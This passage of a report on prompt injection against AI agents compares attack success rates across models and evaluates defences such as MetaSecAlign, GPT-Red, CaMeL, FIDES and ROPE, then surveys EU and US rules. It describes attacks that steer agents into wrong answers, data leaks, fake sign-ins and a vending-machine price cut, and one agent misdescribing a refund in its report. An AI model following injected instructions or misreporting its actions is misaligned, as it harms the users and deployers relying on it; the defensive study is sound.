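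An agent may also carry out the attacker's action alongside the user's task. Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their own detector added, and revised attacks still succeeded in 84.2 per cent of tasks. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task.

### Goals close to the user's task

Most tests give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password while the agent is paying a bill. A model can do well on these tests by rejecting anything off-topic. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also resist a goal that resembles the correct result.

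In one example, the user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment of 50, and an injected instruction is to set up the same payment to the same recipient, but for 51. In another, the user asks for the next line of a program, and the injected instruction is to write a line that stops the program from checking security certificates.

A language model generated such goals from the correct answer to each task. Some were errors, and others were harmful, such as revealing private information. Three experts checked a sample and judged by majority that 91 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in language tasks were wrong. The researchers gave each attack three fixed attempts per task and did not count any outcome that the model also produced without an attack. The table gives the attack success rates for 1,399 language tasks, such as answering questions about a document.

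| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Every model was more vulnerable when the attacker's goal was related to the user's task. The gap was widest in programming tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol never followed an unrelated instruction but wrote the incorrect code the attacker wanted in 56.6 per cent of cases and harmful code in 49.5 per cent. This fits GPT-5.6's poor result on long documents, where the attacker's goals were also close to the user's task.

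The models also followed related instructions more often than unrelated ones when acting as agents. On AgentDojo, attacks aimed at a wrong action succeeded in 7.5 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 5 and 32.4 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 1.5 and 2.3 per cent for unrelated goals. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because Gong and colleagues counted a matching tool call as a success for related goals but used AgentDojo's own check of changes to the environment for unrelated ones.

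The attacks may be harder to prepare in practice, because the model that wrote them could read the user's request and a correct answer. A supplier would have to guess both. That is fairly easy in purchasing, since the supplier knows its bid will be compared with others and wants it to come first. The researchers also switched reasoning off or kept it low for all the models except MetaSecAlign, so those models might do better with more reasoning.

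### Why the figures do not form one ranking

Two of these studies tested four of the same models, and the attack success rates differ enormously.

| Test | Attempts | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, unrelated goal | 3, fixed text | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 15.5% |
| Gong and colleagues, wrong answer | 3, fixed text | 9.6% | 35.7% | 36.2% | 51.3% |
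| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | 150, revised text | 30% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Argon attacking | 320, revised text | 94% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Depending on which test it cites, a company could say that Gemini 3.7 Flash resists 99.7 per cent of attacks or 6 per cent. The tests differ in the number of attempts, the attacker's goal, the model's reasoning setting and the rule for counting a success.

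The definition of a successful attack can by itself change how resistant a model appears. Chen and colleagues also ran models once on each attacked page and recorded whether they followed the injected instruction at all, even just by adopting a tone or format it asked for. Sonnet 5 did so on at least 19.7 per cent of pages, although the original injections achieved their full goal in 2.1 per cent of the tasks in the adaptive test.

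The single-run test included two of the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 followed injections on at least 15.8 per cent of pages and GPT-6 Astra on at least 1.6 per cent. Both figures cover only pages where the model had correctly identified the injection when asked to look for one in a separate test. The gap may not mean that Astra is far more resistant, because neither model took part in the adaptive test, where the attacker could revise the text. GPT-5.5 did much better than Sonnet 5 in the single-run test, at 2.0 per cent, but much worse in the adaptive test.

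The average from INFUSE is even harder to compare with other results. Nguyen and colleagues had 19 models carry out programming and administrative tasks by typing commands. The attacks included stealing passwords, creating administrator accounts and installing unverified software. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded according to a language-model judge, and 15.4 per cent according to fixed checks for evidence such as altered files.

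The 19 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, so the average doesn't represent any particular product, and certainly not the best models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2 per cent, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. Its rate on the fixed checks was 11.4 per cent. GPT-5's rate was 26.3 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary part of the job, and still completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs.

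Results can also change with the software that runs the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded against their own simple agent and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex. Only 22 per cent succeeded again, though some of the others would probably also have failed on a second run of the original agent.

Comparing models within one study is more useful than comparing results across studies, provided that the study's attacker, attempts and goals resemble what the deployer expects to face. The purchasing department would learn more from tests of attacks that try to cause wrong answers than from a lower attack success rate on unrelated tool calls.

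### Inputs above 100,000 tokens

None of the success rates in this section comes from a test known to have used more than 100,000 tokens of context. In the detection part of BrowseSafe++, the researchers cut the Markdown text of pages to 40,000 characters, or about 10,000 tokens by Google's ratio. INFUSE's tasks are long because they involve many commands, which does not necessarily fill a large context window.

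*On Task, Off Track* includes two versions of HotpotQA, a public set of questions, one with retrieved passages and one with long documents. Instructions to give a wrong answer succeeded less often with long documents on five of the seven models. On Opus 5, for example, they succeeded 17 per cent of the time with long documents and 25 per cent with retrieved passages. The rate was slightly higher with long documents on the other two, MetaSecAlign and DeepSeek. Each version has only about 100 questions, and the attacks were not the same in both, so the difference may not be due to length.

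It is therefore unknown whether Argon or Opus 5 would resist an instruction buried in the pump company's 460,000-token prompt as well as they resist one in a short tool result.

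## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Training, warnings and detectors make the purchasing assistant less likely to follow an instruction injected into a bid, but some attacks still get through. A company can also assume that the assistant will sometimes follow such an instruction, and use ordinary software to block the harmful action. If the mail server rejects every message from the assistant to an outside address, no wording in a bid can make the assistant email a contract to a stranger.

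Blocking actions gives firmer protection, but it also stops some legitimate work and does nothing about a shortlist that a dishonest supplier has influenced.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Most developers keep the details of this training secret, but Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-SecAlign* how they made MetaSecAlign from Meta's Llama models. They added a new type of message, "input", alongside the system and user messages, for documents and tool results. They then trained the model to use the contents of that message without following any instructions in it.

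For each training example, they took a request with some data and planted an unrelated request in the data. In one example, the user wants a recipe for omelette, and the data also contain a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is the recipe that the original model gives when the question about yoga is absent. The bad answer is its reply to the question alone. Training minimises this quantity:

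loss = −log σ(β(g − b))

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good answer has become since training began, and b is the same quantity for the bad answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between g and b counts. At the start g and b are both zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, and β is 1, then σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

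An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the planted request at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it read. In AgentDojo's tasks, that instruction is often the user's own, so the model did nothing. Chen and colleagues removed this shortcut by moving about half of the planted requests to the beginning of the data. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. WASP is a web navigation benchmark. The last row comes from an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to improve the attack's wording.

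| Measure | Original model | SecAlign | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, static attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Simple instructions, adaptive attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The rise in completed AgentDojo tasks is specific to this model, which before the training often made no tool calls or repeated the same call. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same training cut successful attacks from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent and lowered the share of tasks completed from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs, so the protection adds almost nothing to a deployer's costs.

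This protection is also easy to overestimate. Nearly half of the adaptive attacks in the table succeeded, and the search by Nasr and colleagues reached a success rate of 96 per cent. The protection depends on the software putting each text in the right message. If an employee pastes a bid into the chat box, the supplier's words arrive as part of the user's request, with nothing to mark them as lower priority.

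### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore trained a second model to keep generating new attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this attacking model and several defending models learned from each other.

In each round, the software picks a task, such as answering email or fixing a program, and marks one tool result or a few files that an outsider could have written. It gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a secret key. The attacker tries versions of its text on a defending model, examines the results and submits its best one. It earns a reward if the attack works and follows the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. The attacker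 tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when it faced a single defender. Facing a varied group made it look for each model's weakness.

OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model, with no safeguards outside the model, in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded. All the attacks that human participants had written for the competition failed.

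GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of attacks in harder tests. The researchers had trained it on the less effective half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more effective half for testing, along with whole sets of tasks. The model resisted from just over 50 to 89 per cent of attacks across these tests. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness remains "far from solved".

GPT-5.6 did poorly in other studies, where attackers wanted a high rating for a paper or a slightly wrong answer, which suggests another limit. Wallace and colleagues list goals for the injections used in training that include leaking data, running untrusted code and deleting files. A model could learn to recognise such actions without learning to distrust a supplier's praise of its own castings. Training against today's attacker also doesn't limit what a better one can do, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Argon.

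GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Its message included invented details suggesting that an administrator had sent it. The messaging system identified the account that sent the message, so a simple program could have rejected the instructions without judging how convincing they were.

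### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested whether existing defences protect agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. They built 360 mock web pages from screenshots of ten real sites and added pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The text of each pop-up looked ordinary, but its button led to a false sign-in form, a page asking for permissions or a harmful download. The button's destination appeared only in the page's code.

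The defences included detectors that inspect the page, guards that compare each proposed click with the user's task, and warnings in the agent's prompt. A language model revised the pop-up for up to ten rounds in response to the defence. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the intended action, such as typing into the fake form, before any alarm was raised.

On average, 91.87 per cent of attacks succeeded across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99 per cent succeeded across 11 set-ups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. These defences all depend on detecting something suspicious in the page or the click, and the attacker had ten attempts to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues did not include a rule that confines the agent to approved sites, which would not depend on how the page or click looks.

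### CaMeL

CaMeL, published in 2025 by the AgentDojo team and others, prevents injected instructions from adding steps to an agent's task. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, a planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the documents, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A second model reads the documents but has no tools.

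For the purchasing assistant, the program might look like this:

| Step | Result | Recorded origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the six bids | Text of the bids | Suppliers | Purchasing staff |
| 2. Search the archive for casting contracts | Past contracts | Company archive | Purchasing staff |
| 3. Ask the model without tools to compare them | Shortlist | Suppliers and archive | Purchasing staff |
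| 4. Look up the purchasing committee | Email addresses | Company directory | All employees |
| 5. Email the shortlist to those addresses | Sent message | | |

Suppose one bid contains an instruction to send an old contract to the supplier. Only the model in step 3 reads that instruction, and that model cannot send email. Its output becomes the shortlist, which the program treats as data. The planning model never receives the instruction, so no extra step enters the program.

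A fixed plan alone is not enough. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send each bidder a question at the address given in its bid. The plan would then contain a legitimate email step, but a supplier could choose where the email went. CaMeL therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, ordinary code checks these records against the company's rules each time the program calls a tool. Before step 5, for example, a rule could require that the addresses come from the request or the company directory, and that every recipient be allowed to read the shortlist.

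The program can contain branches, such as copying in the finance director if the best price exceeds last year's by 10 per cent. A bid can affect which branch runs but cannot add a new one.

### When one agent passes work to another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when the purchasing assistant asks another agent for help. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated the instruction as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which read the whole message as coming from its user. The third agent wrote a plan with an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

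The researchers fixed this by sending the request and the data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model reads only the request. They compared the versions on a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, with five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected separately and 0 per cent with the separate channels. They switched off CaMeL's rules about origins and readers for these tests, so the figures measure only the protection from fixed plans. A rule about who may read applicants' details could have stopped the email to the outsider.

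### What CaMeL costs

*CapLite* (2026) compares CaMeL with other defences on small language models. It proposes its own defence, also called CapLite, which does not rely on the model to write plans or security rules. The study ran 13,935 attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | About 29% | 93,700 |
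| DRIFT | 214 | 35% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 36% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 41% | 63,400 |

An agent without a defence used 28,000 tokens per task, so CaMeL more than tripled the number of tokens the company would pay for. This ratio may not hold for the pump company, because most of its bill would come from reading 460,000 tokens of bids and contracts, with or without CaMeL. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also ran much more slowly than defences that add a warning or filter the input. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 33 of 41 published defences need extra computation, and 18 rely heavily on an additional language model.

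The larger drawback is that CaMeL leaves some tasks unfinished. Small models are bad at writing the programs it needs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own version lost less utility with stronger models. But a better model does not help when the plan can't be written in advance. If an employee says "do what John's email asks", the planning model can't plan the steps because they depend on the email. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark full of tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it reads.

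### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system Microsoft researchers built to recover some of this flexibility. The agent chooses its steps one at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns text from an outsider, FIDES stores it and shows the agent only a name for it, such as "email 1, body". The agent can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it, or have a model that has no tools summarise it.

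Each piece of data carries two labels. One says whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read the result. If purchasing and legal staff may read an old contract, and purchasing and finance staff may read a bid, only purchasing staff may read a comparison of the two. The software applies two rules, separately or together:

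- The agent may take an important action only if no untrusted text influenced that choice.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The agent can open a stored text, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so the first rule blocks important actions. FIDES offers a way around this for simple questions. For example, the agent can ask the model that has no tools whether an email contains a meeting request, and force it to answer yes or no. That answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent act on it.

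With GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's static attacks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. The next table shows the share of tasks each version completed without an attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75% | 37% | 59% |
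| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Part of the loss comes from GPT-4o mixing up the names of stored texts. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it acts, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. The rules themselves cause other losses, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is also what an attacker would want.

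In the test that produced the perfect security score, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of field that AgentDojo's attackers use. A company has to do this labelling without knowing where the attacks will come from. The score also doesn't cover the yes-or-no feature, which the researchers left out because few of the tasks needed it.

### ROPE and MELON

ROPE loosens the restrictions further. The agent reads everything and plans freely, and the software checks only the values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request, without any outside text, and decides which sources may supply each of these values. The values can come from the request, from a sender the user named, or from the user's protected records. The mail system confirms who sent each email, so a stranger cannot pass as a sender the user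 named by signing an email "Alice".

During the task, a fixed program searches the permitted sources for each proposed value. It accepts only a complete match, so a permitted source that mentions "notevil.com" does not permit an email to "evil.com". Rewording an injected instruction does not affect this check.

Ma and colleagues used AgentLAB's ready-made long attacks to compare ROPE with other defences on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Without a defence, 29 to 71 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded against ROPE, and the agents completed 41 to 47 per cent of their tasks under attack. MELON, the defence that runs the model twice, let through at most 0.4 per cent of attacks, but the agents completed only 14 to 27 per cent of their tasks. Nasr and colleagues had shown that MELON also fails against an attacker who knows how it works.

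On AgentDyn, at most 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against ROPE. When not under attack, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 37 per cent of tasks with ROPE, compared with 47 per cent with no defence. Among the other defences that allowed few successful attacks, DRIFT did best, with the agent completing 18 per cent of tasks. ROPE's developers reported these figures, and all the models tested are old. Attacks that a program adapted to ROPE did hardly any better than fixed ones.

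This defence needs a capable model to read the request and decide which rules to relax. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8. When they used Gemini 3 Flash instead, it relaxed too many rules, and 5.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. A company can forbid the model to relax any rule, which stopped every attack in this test, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed only 15 to 18 per cent of its tasks.

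ROPE also blocked some routine work. In one task, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which anyone could have altered, so ROPE blocked the payment. Of 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused an action, 83 failed for this reason. The pump company would meet the same problem with every new supplier. It could have a person confirm the account number once and enter it in the supplier register, and ROPE would then accept it from there.

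### When the document is supposed to influence the result

A company reads a supplier's bid to decide whether that supplier should win the contract, so no rule about the origin of data can keep the bid from affecting its own ranking. In the CaMeL example, the model without tools still reads all six bids and writes the shortlist. If a sentence gets the model to put one supplier first, only the content of the shortlist changes. Every check still passes, and the program emails the shortlist to the right committee.

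The published results include this failure, although it can be hard to see in the headline figures. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the fixed tests, 23 did harm only through the agent's answer, by getting it to recommend a particular hotel. Another 21 put something harmful, such as a phishing link, into a message to a recipient the user had chosen. Costa and colleagues' count of attacks on FIDES excludes those that changed an answer's wording without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. That is reasonable for a system designed to control actions, but it leaves out the attack that should worry a purchasing department most.

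Limiting the answer to yes or no does not help here either. If a model reads a résumé and reports whether the applicant is qualified, that one word is the whole decision the applicant wants to change.

The company can have an ordinary program rank the bids instead of the model. The model without tools would extract the price, delivery time and warranty length from each bid, and the program would rank the bids by a published formula. An instruction to rank one bid first would then have no effect. A supplier could still trick the model into extracting a wrong figure, but someone can compare a dozen figures with the original pages in a few minutes. A supplier could also state a false delivery time, but buyers had to deal with false promises long before they used AI.

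No formula can determine whether an engineering proposal is sound or whether an applicant would make a good manager. For such decisions, the model's assessment can be one of several inputs, and a person has to read the documents that matter. This loses much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Simpler restrictions

Most companies will not build CaMeL or ROPE themselves, but they can remove some of the actions that an attacker needs. The studies described here did not measure how much removing each action helps, so the argument for doing so is based on how known attacks worked.

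**Permissions.** The purchasing assistant needs to email only the purchasing committee. It needs to read contracts for castings, but perhaps not the whole archive. If the mail server and the archive enforce these limits, an injected instruction cannot override them, whereas the model may not follow a limit that is only stated in its prompt. In the earlier calculation of losses, reducing the number of records within reach reduced the expected loss proportionally. The drawback is that an employee who needs an older contract has to fetch it or ask for wider access.

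The company can stop the assistant's answers from loading images or showing clickable links, and stop its web tool from opening any address the model composed. Partial filters work less well, as EchoLeak showed. A list of complete, fixed addresses is safer than a list of approved sites, though even fixed addresses can leak data if an attacker can choose the order in which the assistant opens them. Without clickable links, employees can't open a source as easily.

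**Separate sessions.** The assistant can read each bid in a new session that has no access to the archive, email or stored memories, so an instruction in one supplier's bid cannot reach a rival's prices. The session should return only fixed fields, such as numbers and choices from a list, because free text could carry the instruction into the next session. Separate sessions may save money, since the assistant no longer rereads all six bids after every tool call. However, the model can no longer detect connections between bids, such as identical paragraphs that suggest collusion.

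**Loading less text** leaves less for an attack like EchoLeak to steal. It also reduces dilution and gives a detector fewer pieces to check, which means fewer false alarms. The risk is that whatever selects the text will leave out a clause the employee needs.

### Asking a person first

Many products ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This can stop an attack that every automatic check missed, but only if the user checks the request. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which users approve requests out of habit, and of attackers who deceive the user as well as the model. They give no measurements. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* treats it as an open question how far users are willing and able to intervene.

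Approvers are likely to become fatigued because they see many requests and almost none are malicious. In the earlier example, 0.2 attacks a month succeeded. Suppose each successful attack produces one email, the assistant sends 2,000 emails a month, and a person must approve each one. The approver would see one malicious request every five months, or about one in 10,000, and would spend almost 17 hours a month on approvals at 30 seconds each. If software allowed internal emails automatically and asked only about the 50 that go to outsiders, approvals would take 25 minutes a month. One request in 250 would then be malicious, provided that attackers always use outside addresses. Malicious requests would still be rare, but a person is more likely to stay alert for 50 requests than for 2,000.

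The approval screen should show the recipient, amount and attachments as the software recorded them. The agent's explanation is unreliable because the injected text may have shaped it. For example, Claude Code described the second refund as a correction in its report, and someone who read only that report would probably have approved it.

### Which products can accept the lost utility

Strict controls suit work with steps known in advance and important values that come from the company's own records, such as paying invoices from registered suppliers. The account number comes from the register, the amount has to match a purchase order, and a person handles anything else. A missed or delayed payment is a minor problem compared with paying a criminal, because that money may be impossible to recover. The same reasoning applies to password resets and payroll changes.

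The AgentDojo tasks give a rough idea of which jobs the rules will hinder. Costa and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of the office tasks required the agent to choose its next step based on what it had read, compared with 44 per cent in banking and 43 per cent in Slack. The rules therefore hinder scheduling meetings and filing documents less than jobs in which people routinely send each other instructions.

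Strict rules about data flow would make an assistant for open-ended research or programming nearly useless, because it has to follow leads that nobody could have listed beforehand. Its deployer can instead let it read widely but give it no confidential data and no way to send anything out, so that an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal little. A programming agent can work on a copy of the code, without passwords, and a person can review its changes.

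The purchasing assistant falls between these cases. The company can tightly restrict the assistant's access to the archive and to email without making it much less useful, because the same few people receive every shortlist. But the company bought the assistant to compare bids, and for that it has to choose between using a formula, spending a person's time and accepting a ranking that a supplier may have influenced.

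## Who must test, and what must they disclose?

The company that trains a model and the company that deploys it can each test things the other cannot. A developer can attack its model before release, read the model's reasoning and retrain it when an attack works. The pump company cannot retrain the model, but unlike the developer, it knows that it will connect the model to a contract archive and an email account.

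Some failures depend on both companies' choices. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, resists injected text much better in a tool's result than in a tool's description. If the developer has tested only tool results, and the pump company then adds a connector with a long description, nobody has tested the model with that description. The pump company may assume that a model with a good published score needs no further test. The combination is also untested whenever the developer replaces the model or a connector's maker rewrites a description.

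Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie*, a Romanian article, recommends testing an AI agent in its real configuration with fictitious data, and again after updating it or adding tools. The law requires similar testing only in some cases.

### Which rules apply to whom

Lawmakers wrote some of the relevant rules for AI, while others cover any computer system.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | Applies from |
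|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing of the model, with records | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Companies that build high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | A yearly audit by an independent third party | 1 January 2028 for the audit |
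| GDPR, Articles 32 and 33 | Organisations of any size that handle personal data | Security measures, including regular testing as appropriate, and notification of breaches | 25 May 2018 |
| DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms | Most financial firms, with the most demanding tests only for those that regulators select | Regular security tests, including simulated attacks on live systems | 17 January 2025 |

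If the pump company is based in the EU, only the GDPR clearly applies to its purchasing assistant. The company does not train models, it is not a financial firm, and comparing bids is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Recruitment is on that list, so a model that screens the company's job applicants would face stricter rules.

### The largest developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

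In this testing, developers only have to look for systemic risks, which the Act defines by their large-scale effects, for example on public health or the EU market. A supplier who fools one purchasing department does not create such a risk. The leading developers test for injections, but Article 55 doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what attack success rate is acceptable.

Customers have no right to see the results of adversarial tests. Authorities must keep what they learn under Article 55 confidential. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a separate rule requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The minimum content, set out in an annex, includes the largest input the model accepts, such as its context window length, but not adversarial test results, which belong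 in a file for regulators. A customer could argue that weak resistance to injections is a limitation the developer has to mention, but the annex does not list it. Developers who release a model's parameters under a free licence do not have to give customers any of this information unless the model has systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that trains a model further on its own documents takes on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

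In the United States, Illinois went further than California and New York, which had already passed similar laws on frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the country's first law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

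Only a handful of models exceed the Illinois law's threshold of 10^26 calculations, which is ten times the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based.

The audit covers whether the developer complies with the law. An auditor could complete it without trying any new attacks on the model, and would have no reason to look at a customer's connectors.

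### High-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to the deployer's problem because it covers the whole system, not just the model. A high-risk system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Although the article does not use the term "prompt injection", it mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and an instruction hidden in a résumé fits that description well.

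The duty falls on whoever builds the system. An employer that buys a finished screening product mainly has to follow the maker's instructions and monitor the product, while one that builds its own from a general-purpose model takes on the maker's duties.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, so without those standards builders have little guidance on how much resistance is enough.

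Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company that starts using a résumé screener in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to follow these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Personal data and financial firms

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies whether or not software uses AI. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, including regular testing of those measures. If an assistant reads strangers' documents and can open files about people, a company probably can't test its security properly without trying injected instructions.

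Article 33 requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Whether a successful injection counts as a breach depends on what it did:

| What the injected instruction achieved | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| The assistant emailed a stranger an old contract with names and phone numbers | Yes |
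| It replaced customers' contact details, as in the Salesforce demonstration | Yes, because unauthorised changes to personal data count |
| It revealed a rival's prices and nothing about any person | No, though a confidentiality agreement may require the company to tell the rival |
| It moved a dishonest bid to the top of the shortlist | No |

The 72 hours begin only when the company knows about the breach, and an attack like EchoLeak may leave nothing for an employee to notice. Playtech adds that when an agent works through an employee's account, its actions can look like the employee's own. The company needs logs that distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, or an investigator may blame the wrong party. If the data leaked from a software supplier's servers, that supplier has to tell the company without undue delay.

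DORA is more specific about testing. All but the very smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Usually every three years, firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers. DORA does not single out AI, but such a test could cover an assistant that helps a bank process payments.

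These simulated attacks take place on live systems, where testers can find permissions that a test copy of the system might lack. But a successful injection could leak real customer data, so the testers need a way to stop the agent quickly.

### NIST's guidance on agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

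Its central term, "control incident", covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, points out that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The term could apply if the purchasing assistant emailed a contract to a stranger on its own initiative, but not if it was following an instruction in a supplier's bid.

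The distinction makes sense for working out what went wrong, but a company may not know the cause when it discovers the email. Many of the practices would help in either case. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several, including giving agents only the access they need, sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and attacking the controls and the monitoring software before relying on them. The agencies also recommend outside auditors.

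NIST's other work was unfinished in December 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft published on 9 November, classifies attacks and defences and defines terms for them, as a basis for later standards. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for guidance on agent incidents and the records investigators need. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October document leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes works for a security company, but the complaint has some basis because the document is mainly for the organisations running the agents.

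### OWASP and the NCSC

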